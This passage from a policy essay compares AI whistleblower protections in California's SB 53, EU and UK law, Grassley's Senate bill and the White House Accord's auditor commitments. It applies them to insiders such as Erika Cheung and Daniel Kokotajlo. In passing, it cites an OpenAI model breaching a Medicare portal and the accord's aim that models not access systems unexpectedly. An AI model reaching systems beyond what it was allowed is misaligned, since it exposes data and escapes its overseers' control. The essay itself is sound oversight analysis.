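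SB 53 gives broader protection to employees who report false statements. It prohibits large developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, so an employee who reports such a statement is reporting a violation and does not have to show that anyone is in danger. The final law also bans contracts that block protected reports. LawAI had criticized the draft for mentioning only rules and policies, because that wording probably would not have covered individual NDAs.

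Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly tell their officers and directors about the reports it receives. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. Theranos's 2012 draft policy had no such safeguard.

### Europe and Britain

Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders and job applicants. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The worker must still report a breach, but that condition is easier to meet under the AI Act than under most American law. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a danger that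 the company has ignored may be a breach.

Britain has protected warnings about health and safety since the 1990s, even when no one is breaking the law. It also voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure. A Google DeepMind researcher in London who told a regulator that a model endangered lives would have a good claim to protection despite the lifetime non-disparagement clause. Criticism of the company's military contracts might not be protected.

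In November 2026 the British government was planning further restrictions on NDAs. The Employment Rights Act 2025 had already provided for voiding agreements that stop workers from talking about harassment or discrimination. Such restrictions would help someone with accusations like Sarah Wynn-Williams's more than a researcher worried about an unsafe model.

### The proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The Senate sent the bill to the committee responsible for labor. The next month, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

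The U.S. Senate bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Under the bill, workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, their supervisors, or colleagues with authority to act. It would not protect reports to the press. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and the company could not force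 the worker into arbitration first.

The danger standard is the bill's most important feature, because it would protect warnings about conduct that is not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. The danger described in the hospital warning above would almost certainly qualify as substantial.

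But the bill as written protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that no comparable federal law has this condition. A whistleblower would have to address both the danger and the company's response, and the company could claim that almost any response, however cosmetic, was appropriate. The bill also may not protect an employee's first warning, which often comes before the company has had a chance to respond. The employee needs only a reasonable belief, which softens the condition but does not remove it.

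The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud on shareholders. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department read the law's wording so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. They also credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers independent contractors.

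Congress was slow with the defence bill in 2026. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a Senate committee's version with the one the full House had passed. On 17 November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged Congress to pass the bill without provisions that Tiahrt thought would hurt the AI chip industry. The whistleblower amendment does not appear to have become law by early December, and many amendments that senators propose to the defence bill never reach the final text.

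The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a much broader bipartisan draft on AI policy that includes some whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues rate Grassley's bill as stronger. Congress does not appear to have passed either.

### The White House Accord

The other federal effort relies on voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

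The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that by 31 December each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

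Each company chooses its own auditor. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but her criticism is easy to check against the published commitments and seems right.

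Even less is known about what the auditors will be allowed to see. The White House has announced no minimum access to unreleased models, agents' logs or staff. Desai argues that an auditor needs enough evidence and the freedom to report bad findings. Without the logs, an auditor could not do much of the reviewer's work in the example of the chief executive's secret project.

The controls also seem to target something other than executive wrongdoing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That description fits OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal very well, but it is a poor fit for an executive's misuse of a model, because the model would be doing what he expected.

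In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to check its compliance. This could be a real improvement at a company whose board can dismiss the chief executive, but it would matter less at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, as Holmes did at Theranos.

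### Four insiders under today's rules

**Erika Cheung at Theranos.** Cheung could now give federal inspectors the Edison's quality-control results in confidence, and the trade-secret immunity would protect her from a trade-secret claim over that report. California law would bar Theranos from punishing her for reporting a violation of laboratory rules. If she also suspected the company was deceiving investors, Theranos could not use her NDA to stop her from telling the SEC.

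Talking to a reporter would be nearly as risky for her as it was in 2015, because none of the American rules in the table protects it. She would depend on a court refusing to enforce her NDA. But she could complain to regulators more safely now.

Suppose a nate employee preparing slides for investors asks to check the automation rate on the company's dashboard, and her manager refuses because the rate is a trade secret. She could report her suspicions to the SEC anonymously. If the agency collected $3 million in penalties, the amount Albert Saniger allegedly received for some of his shares, she could receive an award of $300,000 to $900,000. If she had seen the rate, she could also give it to the SEC without fear of a trade-secret claim.

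She has not seen the figure, though, and none of these rules entitles her to. She could tell the SEC only what the company promises investors and that it won't show her the figure, which is a weak tip. If she used a colleague's password to open the dashboard, she would put herself at legal risk, because the trade-secret immunity does not excuse unlawful access. By restricting the dashboard, nate would have made it harder and legally riskier for her to learn the truth.

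**Daniel Kokotajlo**, who worked at OpenAI, would be better protected today if he wanted to warn the government. SB 53 would prevent OpenAI from using a contract to stop him from reporting a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, if his job included assessing or managing such risks. Rule 21F-17 already protected his right to go to the SEC.

However, he wanted to be free to criticize OpenAI in public, which none of these rules protects. Grassley's bill might not have solved his problem either. It forbids an employer to punish someone for providing information to the listed recipients, but OpenAI threatened his equity because he would not sign. Under the bill, OpenAI could not have used the agreement against an employee who reported to Congress, but an employee deciding whether to sign might not have known that.

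Gitau and colleagues propose two changes that would help. The first would forbid companies to impede or discourage protected reports, as Rule 21F-17 does for reports to the SEC. The second would state that whistleblowers can recover equity, because the bill mentions back pay but not shares. With both changes, Kokotajlo could lawfully have warned a senator, but he might still have lost his money for criticizing the company on a podcast.

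**An AI worker who sees a grave danger that breaks no law** may or may not be protected, depending largely on where she lives and how large the danger is. In California, SB 53 would cover her if the danger was catastrophic and her job was one the law covers. The state's general whistleblower law would not, since it requires a violation. New York's law covers dangers as well as violations, and so does an Illinois law quoted by LawAI, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states. In Britain she would have a good case if the danger was to health or safety.

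Current federal law would give her almost no protection. The trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation, and there is none. Grassley's bill would help a great deal, but it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. If her warning contained a trade secret, the company could argue that revealing it was unlawful and therefore unprotected. A judge might well reject this argument, since it would defeat much of the purpose of protecting warnings about dangers that break no law. Congress could settle the question by extending the trade-secret immunity to these warnings.

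She would also struggle to prove retaliation. Grassley's bill would require her to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if an employer acted against a whistleblower within 90 days, unless the employer could show otherwise. That presumption could have helped the OpenAI safety executive who was fired in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. If her objection had counted as a protected report, OpenAI would have had to prove that it fired her for another reason.

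### What an employee has to know first

All of these laws depend on someone knowing enough to make a report, and compartmentalization can prevent that. They do help people who know only part of the story, because an employee generally needs a reasonable belief, not proof. LawAI recommends a designated government office to receive reports about AI. Such an office could also combine clues from different teams. In the example of the secret project, it could connect a report about the codename with one about the short list of cleared staff, if the employees who noticed these things thought they were worth reporting.

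The three engineers in that example would know much more, and one of them might refuse to collect information on the regulators. Grassley's bill does not explicitly protect such a refusal. Gitau and colleagues would add protection for workers who disobey an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

Outside auditors could find what compartmentalized staff cannot, but they have weak protection too. Gitau and colleagues point out that many outside evaluators work for their own organizations, not the AI developer, so the bill would not protect them against the developer. An evaluator could discover that a company had reported only its best test results and still have no claim if the company retaliated. Many of the people who will conduct audits under the White House Accord would probably lack protection for the same reason. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom a developer gives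 access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

Some disclosure duties do not depend on a whistleblower. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency-services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. This partly achieves the reporting that Charnock and colleagues propose. But the company writes the summaries, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover an executive who spies on a dozen officials.

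### Leaks and mistaken reports

Companies have good reason to fear a whistleblower law that is too broad. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's employee and obtain the rival's algorithms or even its model weights, and criminals could learn to reproduce dangerous capabilities.

These are strong arguments against protecting every public disclosure, but not against protecting reports to a secure government office. LawAI suggests protecting only reports to such an office if companies remain worried. An employee can also usually describe a danger without sharing the model's weights.

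Grassley's bill is looser because it lets a worker report to any member of Congress and does not require confidentiality. An AI company could reasonably worry, as the arbitrator in Wynn-Williams's case did, that legislators would repeat what they heard. Congress could require confidential handling and still let workers report to legislators. Keeping that option would be worthwhile because an agency may ignore a warning or have no power to act on it.

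Gitau and colleagues, by contrast, want to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. This is riskier, since an employee may wrongly decide that a danger is imminent, and nobody can retract a published exploit. But without such an exception, a worker whose government did nothing could have no protected way to warn the people in danger. A fair compromise might protect public statements that a danger exists, but not the release of technical details.

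Whistleblowers will sometimes be wrong. An engineer who sees one alarming test may not know that another team has already fixed the problem, and compartmentalization makes such mistakes more likely. A false alarm could delay a useful product or damage a colleague's reputation. The reasonable-belief standard deliberately protects honest mistakes, because employees who had to be certain would rarely report anything.

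How much harm a mistaken report does depends mostly on who receives it. If the engineer tells an official in confidence, the official can ask the company for the later test and close the matter. The company can make such mistakes rarer by letting its safety staff see the results they need, which would harm it much less than a public accusation would.
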